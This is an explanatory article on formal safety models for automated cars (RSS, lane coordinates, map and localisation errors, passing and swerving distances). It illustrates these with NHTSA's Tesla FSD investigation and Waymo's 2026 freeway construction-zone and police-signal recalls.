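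NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crash reports. By the time it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD relies only on cameras to observe the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

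In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or didn't alert the driver until just before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar environments, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The degraded images caused FSD to miss the vehicle. If the warning software relied on the same images, as seems likely in a camera-only car, then the miss and the lack of a timely warning were a common-cause failure.

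Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla has said that a newer technique, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation from glare. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

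On 2 July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for much more detail in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. Proving a camera-based car safe would require the same figures, because they determine how fast the car can travel and still stop for what it detects. NHTSA also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

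The investigation was still under way in mid-October 2026 and covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

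## How does a car misread the layout of a road?

A car can detect every vehicle around it, measure the distances well, and still be wrong about which lane each vehicle is in, which way that lane runs or whether it is open. RSS assumes all of this information is correct. If the road layout is wrong, the controller can correctly prove that its driving is safe for that layout, but the proof may not hold on the actual road.

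### How lane coordinates work

Straight-line distance is of little use on a winding road. Two cars on opposite arms of a hairpin bend might be 15 m apart across the verge but 100 m apart along the road, and one would have to drive the 100 m to hit the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore convert every position into lane coordinates before applying any rule.

They describe the centre of a lane as a smooth curve with a direction of travel, built from straight pieces and circular arcs. Every point p in the lane then has the form

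p = r(Y) + α w(Y) n(Y)

where

- Y is how far along the lane the point lies;
- r(Y) is the point on the centre line at Y;
- w(Y) is the width of the lane there;
- n(Y) is an arrow of length one at right angles to the centre line;
- α (alpha) is the sideways position, from −½ at one edge of the lane to ½ at the other.

The lane coordinates are the pair (Y, α). Each point has exactly one such pair if the radius of every bend is at least twice the width of the lane. For a lane 3.6 m wide, the radius must be at least 7.2 m. The researchers say every practical road meets this condition.

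Because α is measured in lane widths, a car that follows the edge of a widening lane stays at ½. Under RSS it has no sideways motion, even though it moves away from the centre line in metres. A car that drives parallel to the centre line of the same lane does have sideways motion under RSS, because the edge moves away from it.

All the later calculations use these numbers. The safe distance is a difference in Y, and the safe sideways distance comes from α. The direction in which Y increases determines whether two cars are following each other or meeting head-on. The proper response is also defined along and across the lane, so a car that gets the lane wrong may brake for the wrong vehicle or steer back towards the wrong line.

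If the software slightly misjudges a road's curve, the error in the lane's position grows quickly with distance. Treating a bend of radius R as straight misplaces the lane sideways by about D²/(2R) at a distance D. A driver would hardly notice a bend with a radius of 3.1 km, but treating it as straight misplaces the lane by 3.6 m, a full lane width, at 150 m.

### The stopped vehicle at 150 metres

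In the previous section's example, a sideways error of 5 m determined whether a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) had to brake for a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. At that distance, an error of less than two degrees in the direction of the vehicle or the lane produces a 5 m sideways error. The braking rate of 3 m/s² is v² / (2D), where v is the car's speed and D is the distance to the vehicle.

The same error along the lane hardly matters. If the stopped vehicle is really 145 m away, the car has to brake at 3.1 m/s² instead of 3.0. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore object to measuring sensing errors in global map coordinates, where both errors count as equally large. They want to measure errors by their effect on the driving decision.

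A wrong lane assignment need not cause a crash if the software corrects it in time. The table shows how hard the car must brake if it keeps its speed until the correction. The figures leave out the response time.

| Distance when the car finds the right lane | Time lost | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | none | 3.0 m/s² |
| 100 m | 1.7 s | 4.5 m/s² |
| 75 m | 2.5 s | 6.0 m/s² |
| 57 m | 3.1 s | 7.9 m/s² (0.8g) |
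| 40 m | 3.7 s | 11.3 m/s² |

On a dry road the car has about three seconds. If it starts braking at 0.8g when it is 40 m from the stopped vehicle, it still hits that vehicle at 59 km/h. The opposite error, mistaking a vehicle on the hard shoulder for one in the lane, makes the car brake on an open motorway for no reason, with the same risk of being hit from behind as when it brakes for a ghost.

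### Wrong priority and wrong direction

At a junction the cars don't share a lane, so RSS measures each car's distance from the area where their routes overlap. Once the car without priority can no longer stop before that area, it must brake, while the car with priority may drive normally.

Suppose a council has moved the stop sign at a crossroads from one road to the other, but the automated car's map still shows the old position. The automated car and a human driver approach on different roads, both at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and equally far from the junction. The automated car is programmed to assume that the human will stop, and the human expects the automated car to stop. With the values from the dry-road example, the human's car needs 25 m to stop, so the automated car detects no problem until both cars are 25 m from the junction.

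RSS then gives the other car half a second to respond before it must brake, so the controller can't tell until then that the driver isn't yielding. Another half second passes before the automated car's brakes act. The automated car now has 10 m left but needs 14 m to stop, and it enters the junction at 29 km/h, about 0.2 seconds behind the other car. If it had assigned priority correctly, it would have begun its proper response with 25 m left and stopped at the line. A more cautious planner might slow down earlier, but the rules don't require it.

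A car can also misread the direction of its lane. Roadworks sometimes put both directions of traffic on one carriageway. Suppose an automated car has missed the temporary signs and is driving at 20 m/s in a lane that now carries oncoming traffic, and another car comes towards it at the same speed. RSS requires the car on the wrong side to brake harder. The automated car's controller treats the other car as the one on the wrong side, so it plans to brake at 4 m/s² and assumes the other driver will brake at 8 m/s² (both rates are illustrative). With the usual response time and acceleration, it calculates a safe distance of 107 m. If the other driver, who is on the correct side, also brakes at 4 m/s², the two cars need 136 m to stop. Starting from 107 m, they collide with each still travelling at 39 km/h. A real driver would probably brake harder than 4 m/s², but the proof can't rely on that.

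The layout also determines which assumptions the controller uses about pedestrians. On a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give pedestrians priority, and with their example values a car must be able to stay half a metre away from somebody standing still. On a fast road with a pavement, the car may assume that nobody will suddenly run out. A controller that mistakes a closed motorway lane for an open one therefore uses assumptions for a road without pedestrians in a place where people are working on foot. It must still brake for a worker it detects in its path, but those assumptions don't make it slow down beforehand.

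### Stored maps and finding a place on them

Many automated cars carry a high-definition map of the lanes, their connections, and the signs and signals that govern them. At a hard junction, the car can look up which of five lanes turns left instead of working it out from a few faded arrows.

The map shows the road as it was on the day of the survey. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) points out that sudden roadworks make the map differ from what the sensors detect, and that the car then has to interpret moved cones, temporary barriers and workers' signals. Updating the map more often helps with a new roundabout, but it helps less with a lane closure that lasts from ten in the evening until five in the morning, because a map updated once a day would be wrong all night. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want ordinary cars to collect map data as they drive and send in small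 amounts of it. This would shorten the delay on busy roads, although the first car to reach a new closure would still have the old map.

Even a perfect map helps only if the car can work out where it is on it, a task called localisation. Satellite positioning alone can be off by metres, especially between tall buildings that reflect the signal, so the car also compares the lane lines, kerbs and poles it detects with those on the map. A car 2 m wide centred in a 3.6 m lane has only 0.8 m to spare on each side, and it needs some of that for imperfect steering.

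*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019), a paper by engineers at Ford, calculates that a car's estimate of its position can be off sideways by at most 0.57 m on US freeways (motorways) and 0.29 m on local streets. To stay within the freeway limit reliably enough, the error would have to be below 0.20 m 95 percent of the time. The paper also sets limits on heading error, because the car projects its lane forwards from its own position. An error of one degree moves that lane by 1.7 m at a distance of 100 m.

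Localisation tends to fail where the surroundings have few distinctive features. In a tunnel or beside a long noise barrier, the software may estimate the car's sideways position well but not its position along the road. Snowbanks can hide the kerbs marked on the map. On a wide motorway, one dashed line looks much like the next, so the software may match the lane lines one lane too far to the left. Every line then fits the map, and the software may report a small uncertainty even though its position estimate is off by 3.6 m.

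### Drawing the lanes while driving

A car can also build its lane map from live camera or lidar data. A neural network identifies the lane lines and centre lines and predicts which lanes lead into which. This method can follow a lane that was moved yesterday, but it depends on what is visible, and snow or a lorry may hide the lines. After roadworks, the old markings may still show through beside the new ones, and a seam of tar can look like a line in low sun. Junctions are hardest because the lanes across them often have no markings.

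| Source of the layout | Typical failure | Possible effect on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Stored map | Roadworks or a new sign since the survey | Closed lane treated as open; wrong priority |
| Localisation | Match shifted by one lane; wrong heading | Vehicles ahead assigned to the wrong lane |
| Live lane lines | Hidden, faded or leftover markings | Wrong centre line or width |
| Live lane connections | Two lanes joined wrongly, or a link left out | Wrong route for another car, or no conflict found at a junction |

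Benchmarks for live mapping mostly report average precision. The network gives each line it draws a confidence value, and a line counts as correct if it lies close enough to a true one. Average precision combines the share of drawn lines that are correct with the share of true lines that the network finds, across all confidence levels. It runs from 0 to 100, but it isn't the percentage of lanes the network gets right.

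OpenLane-V2, a public benchmark from 2023, also scores connections. Its overall score is

OLS = ¼ ( DET_l + DET_t + √TOP_ll + √TOP_lt )

with every term between 0 and 1. DET_l scores the centre lines and DET_t the traffic lights and signs. TOP_ll scores the connections between lanes, and TOP_lt scores whether the network has linked each light or sign to the lanes it governs.

TopoPoint, a network published in 2025, scored 48.8 out of 100 on the benchmark's main data. It scored 31.4 for centre lines, 55.3 for lights and signs, 28.7 for lane connections and 30.0 for linking signs to lanes. The last two matter most for working out priority at a junction, and they were the lowest. The overall score averages all four, but it first raises the last two by taking their square roots as fractions, so 0.287 becomes 0.54. Without that step, the average would be 36. Later networks have probably improved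 on these scores.

A higher score would not show that the lanes are accurate enough for RSS. The benchmark tests centre lines at tolerances of 1, 2 and 3 m and averages the results. A centre line that is 1.8 m off runs along the edge of a 3.6 m lane but still passes at two of the three tolerances. The benchmark also scores each moment separately, so the score doesn't show whether a car misreads a junction for a tenth of a second or for the whole approach.

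A network can also score well in tests by recognising a street from its training data and recalling the lanes. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined nuScenes and Argoverse 2, the two datasets that most of this research uses. Over 80 percent of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, and 40 percent in Argoverse 2, lay within 5 m of a place in the training data. When the researchers separated the training and test locations properly, the scores dropped sharply. A network that recalls lanes may, like a stored map, show the lane that was there before the roadworks.

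### Checking a map or a position formally

Software can find some map errors by checking the map's logic, without comparing the map to the road. *Map Verification and Repairing Using Formalized Map Specifications* (Maierhofer, Ballnath and Althoff, 2023) expresses rules for maps in higher-order logic and presents a tool that checks a map against them and repairs violations. The rules cover the geometry of lanes and boundaries, which lanes are neighbours, and the signs and junctions. For example, if a map lists lane B as lane A's left neighbour and both run the same way, it should also list A as B's right neighbour. Another rule is that a lane should begin where the one before it ends.

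Such checks are worth doing because a missing connection can undermine more than one kind of proof. Pek's online verification, for example, computes where other road users could go if they obey the rules. If the map lacks a turning lane, the result may leave out the path of a car that is legally about to use it. But a consistent map can still be wrong, because a map that was accurate last month will pass every check even if the junction has since changed.

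For localisation, engineers have borrowed a method from aviation called integrity monitoring. The software computes a protection level, a distance that the position error should exceed only with a tiny, stated probability. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, which is the largest error the car can tolerate, the car must not rely on the position estimate.

With errors that follow a bell curve, the protection level is a multiple of the standard deviation σ (sigma), a measure of the typical error. For a chance of about one in 100 million, the multiple is 5.7, so a σ of 0.10 m gives a protection level of 0.57 m, just within the freeway limit above. But the error from a match that is off by one lane doesn't follow this curve. The software has to handle such a mismatch separately, using a probability that somebody has to estimate.

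The protection level also covers only the car's position on the map. If a road crew has moved the lane by a metre, a position estimate accurate to 10 cm still keeps the car in the old lane. The car can then drive towards the crew's cones while passing both the map check and the position check.

### Waymo's closed freeways

In 2026 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for roadworks. These events show how often a well-equipped fleet can make this mistake, and how hard it can be to establish the cause. They aren't evidence that a theorem failed, because Waymo has not published a proof for its driving software.

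Waymo began freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo's account of its cars entering construction zones the following spring is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed on 17 June. On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June.

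The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone "and continue driving at speed".

Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS that in May his Waymo sped up through a construction zone on the way to San Francisco, with police in pursuit. As the car approached a merge, he said, "One lane was gone, another lane was, who knows where it was" (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). His account is consistent with the car having lost track of the lanes, but a passenger can't see what the software had recognised.

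According to the amended recall report that NHTSA received on 2 July, Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote staff help more when a car has entered a zone. It began updating the cars on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June. Slowing down is probably the most useful of these measures for safety, because the car slows before the software has confirmed a construction zone.

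After the fix, Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In one case, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The 9 November incidents came three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures, Infobae notes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of these incidents.

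On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, both for testing and for carrying passengers. It cited the construction zones and a separate incident with a police rolling roadblock. The DMV said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", and a spokesman said the latest incidents had happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). CBS News reports that Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

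On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the entire fleet. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on a remedy. The interim fix is to keep the cars off freeways.

### Were these layout errors?

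In the Phoenix events, the cars clearly misread the road layout. According to the recall report, they did not recognise the ramp closures, so they treated a closed route as open. The closures were planned, so somebody knew about them before the cars arrived. Waymo's decision to improve how it identifies planned closures suggests that this information either hadn't reached the cars or hadn't affected their routes.

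The Bay Area events in May are harder to classify. The recall report filed with NHTSA says the software wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. A car that didn't recognise the zone misread the layout, but one that recognised it and drove between the cones to avoid something it rated as worse made a bad decision despite reading the layout correctly. The report doesn't specify which cause or causes applied to each of the seven cars. In *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, Jacobs sees a pattern that suggests difficulty with temporary lane layouts. That may well be right for some of the cars, but the filing doesn't establish it.

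The cause of the autumn incidents is unclear from the published accounts. The Straits Times reports that, according to Waymo, a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving there in "unusual circumstances". The software may have missed the closures again, recognised them too late, or still given them too little weight. Each problem would need a different fix, and better maps would help only with the first two.

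Many of the events happened on the same few days. Five of the six Phoenix events happened on one day, and all seven of the Bay Area events in May also happened on a single day. At least six of the eleven autumn incidents happened on two days. The cars run the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. Human drivers make more varied mistakes. For estimating risk, the 24 events therefore provide much less information than 24 independent observations would. But an operator that quickly notices the first car's mistake can close that stretch of road to its other cars.

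Waymo filed a second recall on the same day because, according to Rivers, its cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. At one intersection, a Waymo followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and it was then in a collision. Neither a stored map nor a live lane map shows an officer's hand signals, so the controller has to remember who has priority when the officer is out of view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

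## What happens when an obstruction forces the car off its marked lane?

A car can read the road layout correctly and still find its lane blocked. Suppose a delivery truck has stopped on a street with one lane in each direction. The automated car behind it can wait, cross the centre line, use the shoulder or reverse. Each option can be safe, but under different assumptions.

| Choice | What the controller has to assume |
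|---|---|
| Wait | Drivers behind notice the stopped car, and the truck eventually moves |
| Cross the centre line | Oncoming drivers brake for a car on their side, and no hidden car is coming too fast |
| Use the shoulder | The shoulder is wide and firm, grips well enough, and has nobody on it |
| Reverse | The road behind is clear, and drivers there can react to a car coming backwards |

Waiting changes the proof least, although stopping in a lane can also be dangerous. The rear-end proof assumes that the front car never drives backwards, so it doesn't cover reversing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that suddenly reverses into a parking space and is hit by the car behind. They suggest that the driver behind may not be responsible, so a reversing car can't rely on the usual rule to protect it.

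Robotaxis sometimes have to reverse. In June 2026 a Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene that had no cones around it, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, according to Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*.

### Passing in the opposing lane

RSS has a separate safe distance for cars that approach each other head-on. It assumes that both cars accelerate during the response time and then brake to a stop. The safe distance is the sum of the distances they cover:

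d_min = ½ (v_1 + v_1,ρ) ρ + v_1,ρ² / (2 a_correct) + ½ (v_2 + v_2,ρ) ρ + v_2,ρ² / (2 a_wrong)

where

- v_1 is the speed of the car on its own side of the road, and v_2 the speed of the car on the wrong side;
- v_1,ρ and v_2,ρ are their speeds after the response time, v_1 + ρ a_max,accel and v_2 + ρ a_max,accel;
- a_correct and a_wrong are the weakest rates at which the two cars will brake.

Suppose the automated car passes the truck at 8 m/s while another car approaches at 14 m/s (50 km/h). Each car takes 1 s to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. The passing car then brakes at 6 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s².

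The passing car covers 9 m during the response time, reaches 10 m/s and needs another 8.3 m to stop. The oncoming car covers 15 m, reaches 16 m/s and needs another 42.7 m to stop. Together, the two cars cover 75 m.

That is enough to avoid a collision but not to finish the pass. If the car has to drive 30 m in the opposing lane, it is there for 3.75 seconds, and the oncoming car travels 52.5 m in that time. To still have 75 m between them when it returns to its lane, the passing car must start with

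75 + 30 + 52.5 = 157.5 m

or about 158 m of clear road. Driving faster hardly helps, because the car spends less time in the wrong lane but needs more room to stop. At 12 m/s it needs 152 m, and at 15 m/s it needs 156 m.

If the car pulls out with only 100 m of clear road, the gap to the oncoming car shrinks to 75 m after about a second, and RSS requires both cars to brake. They stop nose to nose beside the truck, without touching. RSS then allows either car to back away, but other traffic may have filled the space behind them.

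Over three-quarters of the 75 m is room for the oncoming car to stop, and the controller has no control over that car. If the oncoming driver takes two seconds to respond instead of one, the safe distance grows to 103 m. If the driver is looking at a phone and never brakes, the automated car stops in time, but the other car still hits it at 50 km/h. When one car follows another, a proof can protect the rear car from its own mistakes, but in the opposing lane the automated car's safety depends on the oncoming driver braking.

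In a head-on approach, low grip lengthens both cars' stopping distances, so one cautious friction value can cover both. When following, by contrast, a car must allow for the car ahead having better grip than expected. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the safe head-on distance in this example is 205 m.

### Seeing past the truck

The car often can't see 158 m ahead past a truck. Suppose its camera is 10 m behind the truck and 1 m to the right of the truck's left side, and the far side of an oncoming car would be 3 m to the left of the truck's left side. The camera can then see the oncoming car only within 40 m. To see it at 158 m from the same distance behind the truck, the camera would have to be 20 cm to the right of the truck's left side. If the camera is in the middle of a car 2 m wide, 80 cm of the car would then stick out to the left of the truck.

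Under RSS, the controller must assume that a hidden spot may contain a vehicle, but it may also assume a limit on that vehicle's speed. Without a limit, the car could never pull out, since a fast enough vehicle could always be hidden further away. With a limit of 14 m/s, the car above can't pass without a better view, because it sees 40 m and needs at least 75 m to avoid a collision. It has to edge out slowly, look, and stop if a vehicle is coming.

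The calculation also assumes that other drivers obey the speed limit. If a hidden driver is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) on this street, the safe distance is 119 m and the pass needs 224 m of clear road. A car that checked for only 158 m of clear road would have started the pass too soon.

### Driving where there are no lanes

RSS mostly works in lane coordinates, but it can still apply when a car leaves its lane, because the 2017 paper also has rules for roads without lanes. Some of these roads, such as the wide roundabout around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris, still have clear routes, and the usual definitions apply to those routes. A car park may have no routes at all, so RSS instead uses trajectories, which give a car's position at every future moment.

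For each car, the controller computes two sets of trajectories. The braking set contains every path the car might take if it brakes after a response time of ρ seconds. The forward set contains every path it might take if it keeps driving within the limits on speed changes and steering.

Two cars are a safe distance apart if no braking trajectory of one comes too close to any braking trajectory of the other. If the distance becomes unsafe, both must brake. The distance is also safe if one car can brake without coming too close to any trajectory in the other's forward set, but the reverse isn't true. This happens when one car follows another across a car park, and only the follower has to brake if the distance becomes unsafe. Once both have stopped, each may drive away from the other.

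To keep these sets small enough to be useful, RSS limits how sharply a car can turn. During the response time, the car's heading and the curve it follows can change only at bounded rates. After that, RSS assumes that a braking car stays on a circular path. If a car can change its heading by at most 0.4 radians per second and has a response time of half a second, its heading can change by up to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, in that time. That change alone can shift its position 10 m ahead by 2 m to either side.

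So it's true that the paper covers travel off marked roads, and missing lane lines alone don't put a car outside RSS. That doesn't mean the car can't crash there, because these rules still take several things as given:

- **Grip.** The braking trajectories assume a minimum braking rate. A car with two wheels on a gravel shoulder may not achieve it, and the uneven grip may turn the car.
- **Road edges.** The definitions compare pairs of road users, so they don't tell the controller where firm ground ends. Engineers can treat a ditch as a stationary obstacle, but the sensing system then has to find it. A check that looks for upright surfaces, as Perception Simplex does, could miss a drop.
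- **Other drivers' conduct.** A van that turns more sharply than the assumed limit leaves the set of trajectories that the controller checked.

The blocked street still has lanes, and the oncoming driver is following one of them. If the automated car switched to the car-park rules, the two cars would be following different definitions of a proper response. The safety argument depends on both cars applying the same rules.

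### Swerving instead of braking

Sometimes an obstruction appears too late for the car to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car following another on a motorway. The leader swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. At 30 m/s, the follower needs 45 m to stop even if it brakes at 10 m/s², and drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS lets the follower assume that the leader would have braked properly for anything in front of it. When that assumption is wrong, the follower must brake and, if possible, swerve.

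RSS requires a swerve only if a suitable one exists. The controller predicts that the other vehicle will keep its current acceleration, or stay stopped once it has stopped. The swerve must avoid that vehicle, end at a safe distance and follow the proper response to all other road users. But RSS doesn't guarantee that the next lane will be free, and its ordinary safe distance relies only on braking.

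*Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, by De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo, calculates how closely a car can follow another if it is allowed to swerve. It replaces RSS's freely moving point with a bicycle model, which has one front and one rear wheel and can't slide sideways. The car swerves by steering one way and then the other at constant speed, so its path consists of two circular arcs.

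A turning car takes up more width because its corners swing out. They therefore draw a box around the car at its greatest angle and calculate how far sideways it must move before that box clears the vehicle ahead. The safe distance for swerving is

d = max { 0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + x_c − x_f } + L

Here x_c is how far along the road the car travels while swerving before it is clear. The term x_f is a cautious estimate of how far the front car travels while braking, and L allows for the lengths of the cars, since distances in the paper are measured from their centres.

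The car also has to be able to brake if the car in front is the one that swerves. De Iaco and colleagues compute a separate distance for that case and use the larger result. Their proof assumes that a car never brakes and swerves at the same time, never drives backwards, and never returns to its old lane after committing to the new one.

When braking and sideways acceleration were both limited to a comfortable 2 m/s², swerving around a stationary object at speeds above 8 m/s took less road than braking. At 20 m/s, being able to swerve shortened the following distance a car needed by 65 to 79 percent.

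Much of that advantage comes from comparing the swerve with gentle braking. With their dimensions, a car at 20 m/s needs about 31 m to swerve around a stationary object, leaving out the response time. Stopping takes 100 m with comfortable braking, but only 25 m at 0.8g. A swerve that used 0.8g of sideways grip would take about 17 m, but it would leave no grip for correcting a mistake.

Swerving has the greatest advantage over braking on slippery roads. Braking distance is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient, while the length of a swerve is roughly inversely proportional to its square root. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, a car at 20 m/s needs 204 m to stop but could in principle swerve clear in about 43 m. However, the comfortable swerve needs a coefficient of at least 0.2, so a car whose controller planned it on this ice would slide.

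De Iaco and colleagues checked the bicycle model against a more detailed simulation with tyre forces. With the same comfort limits, the two models' distances differed by 0.7 to 7.7 percent at speeds up to 15 m/s. They haven't tested the proof on curved roads or extended it to a road full of cars. The proof also requires a free lane or shoulder beside the car. If that lane carries oncoming traffic, the car needs the head-on safe distance as well.

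### Which rule should the car break?

If the centre line beside the delivery truck is solid, the car can't both obey the marking and continue its trip. A controller that treats every traffic rule as absolute will keep the car stopped until the truck leaves.

A rulebook is a formal way to resolve such conflicts. For each rule, it gives every possible path a score that is zero if the path obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. The rules are ranked by importance. To choose between two paths, the software compares their scores on the top rule and moves down the ranking only if they tie. Some rulebooks leave certain pairs of rules unranked, so more than one path may be acceptable.

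Here is how this could work for the parked truck, with the most important rule at the top:

| Rule and violation score | Wait | Pass without looking | Edge out, look, then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the safe distance: metres short | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Stay behind the solid line: metres driven over it | 0 | 30 | 35 |
| Don't delay the trip: seconds lost | 1,200 | 0 | 10 |

The software rules out passing blind because of the safe distance. It then chooses to wait rather than edge out and pass, because waiting puts the car 0 m over the line instead of 35 m. It does not consider the twenty-minute delay. Swapping the bottom two rules makes the car edge out and pass, but it would then also cross a solid line to save one second behind a slow cyclist, because any delay would count as worse than any distance over the line.

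Engineers can fix this by rewriting the delay rule so that it applies only after, say, two minutes behind a parked vehicle. The car's behaviour then depends on whether the software can tell a parked truck from one waiting at a red light. A proof can show that the car picks the best path under the ranking, but people still have to decide whether the ranking is right.

In the amended recall report it submitted to NHTSA on 2 July 2026, Waymo listed wrongly prioritising other freeway hazards as one possible cause of its construction-zone incidents.

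An earlier recall may involve a similar conflict. Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off before the bus had turned off its red lights or folded in its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) also mentions that Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. If that feature contributed, a sensible rule against blocking a bus overrode a more important rule protecting the children getting on it. Waymo updated its software, but The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that most of the violations under a new NHTSA inquiry happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

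### A moving roadblock and a hidden police officer

On 6 November 2026 a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The officers were running a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear debris or a crash further on, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before police blocked its way.

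A car could pass the moving roadblock without breaking any RSS distance rule. When the patrol car is on the left side of the road, the lanes on the right are empty, and the shoulder may be wide enough to drive on. The police have closed these lanes, but the closure moves with the patrol car and isn't on any map. Hogan doubts that the Waymo would have hit anything, but points out that workers ahead may believe the road is closed. Published accounts don't establish whether the software failed to recognise the roadblock or recognised it and gave it too low a priority.

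The hand-signal recall stems from a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic. A Waymo stopped when an officer told it to, but cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to the description of Waymo's filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September, about two months before it filed the recall.

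The car recognized the officer's signal but didn't keep following it. The controller needs to store the instruction and also detect when the officer has finished and left, or the car could wait at the junction indefinitely.

The large obstruction alone should have made the car cautious, because RSS requires the car to allow for a vehicle hidden behind it. The speed the car must allow for depends on who has priority, so a mistake about the officer's signal also weakens the protection against hidden traffic.

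### Asking a person for help

When the software can't work out a scene, the car can ask a person at a remote centre for help. Waymo describes its system in *Advice, not control* (2026). Its remote staff don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. They answer requests from a car, which can accept or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

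This arrangement suits a verified controller well because the controller can still check the head-on safe distance and refuse to pull out if a person suggests going round the truck. The connection also doesn't have to be fast enough for steering. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, but a proof would need a maximum delay.

Advice is more dangerous when it supplies a fact that the controller can't check. In Austin on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, according to the preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB),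 *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Five other vehicles passed the bus, so the Waymo did no worse than those human drivers. But its software had stopped the car in the right place, and the human's wrong answer then made it less safe. A planning proof wouldn't have prevented this, because that answer would have changed the controller's description of the road.

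Tesla lets remote staff drive the car themselves. In July 2025, also in Austin, a Tesla robotaxi wouldn't move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took over, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h). In January 2026 another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) described both crashes when it reported a third, in Houston. Neither Austin car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A safety proof covers remote driving only if the verified controller can still overrule the operator.

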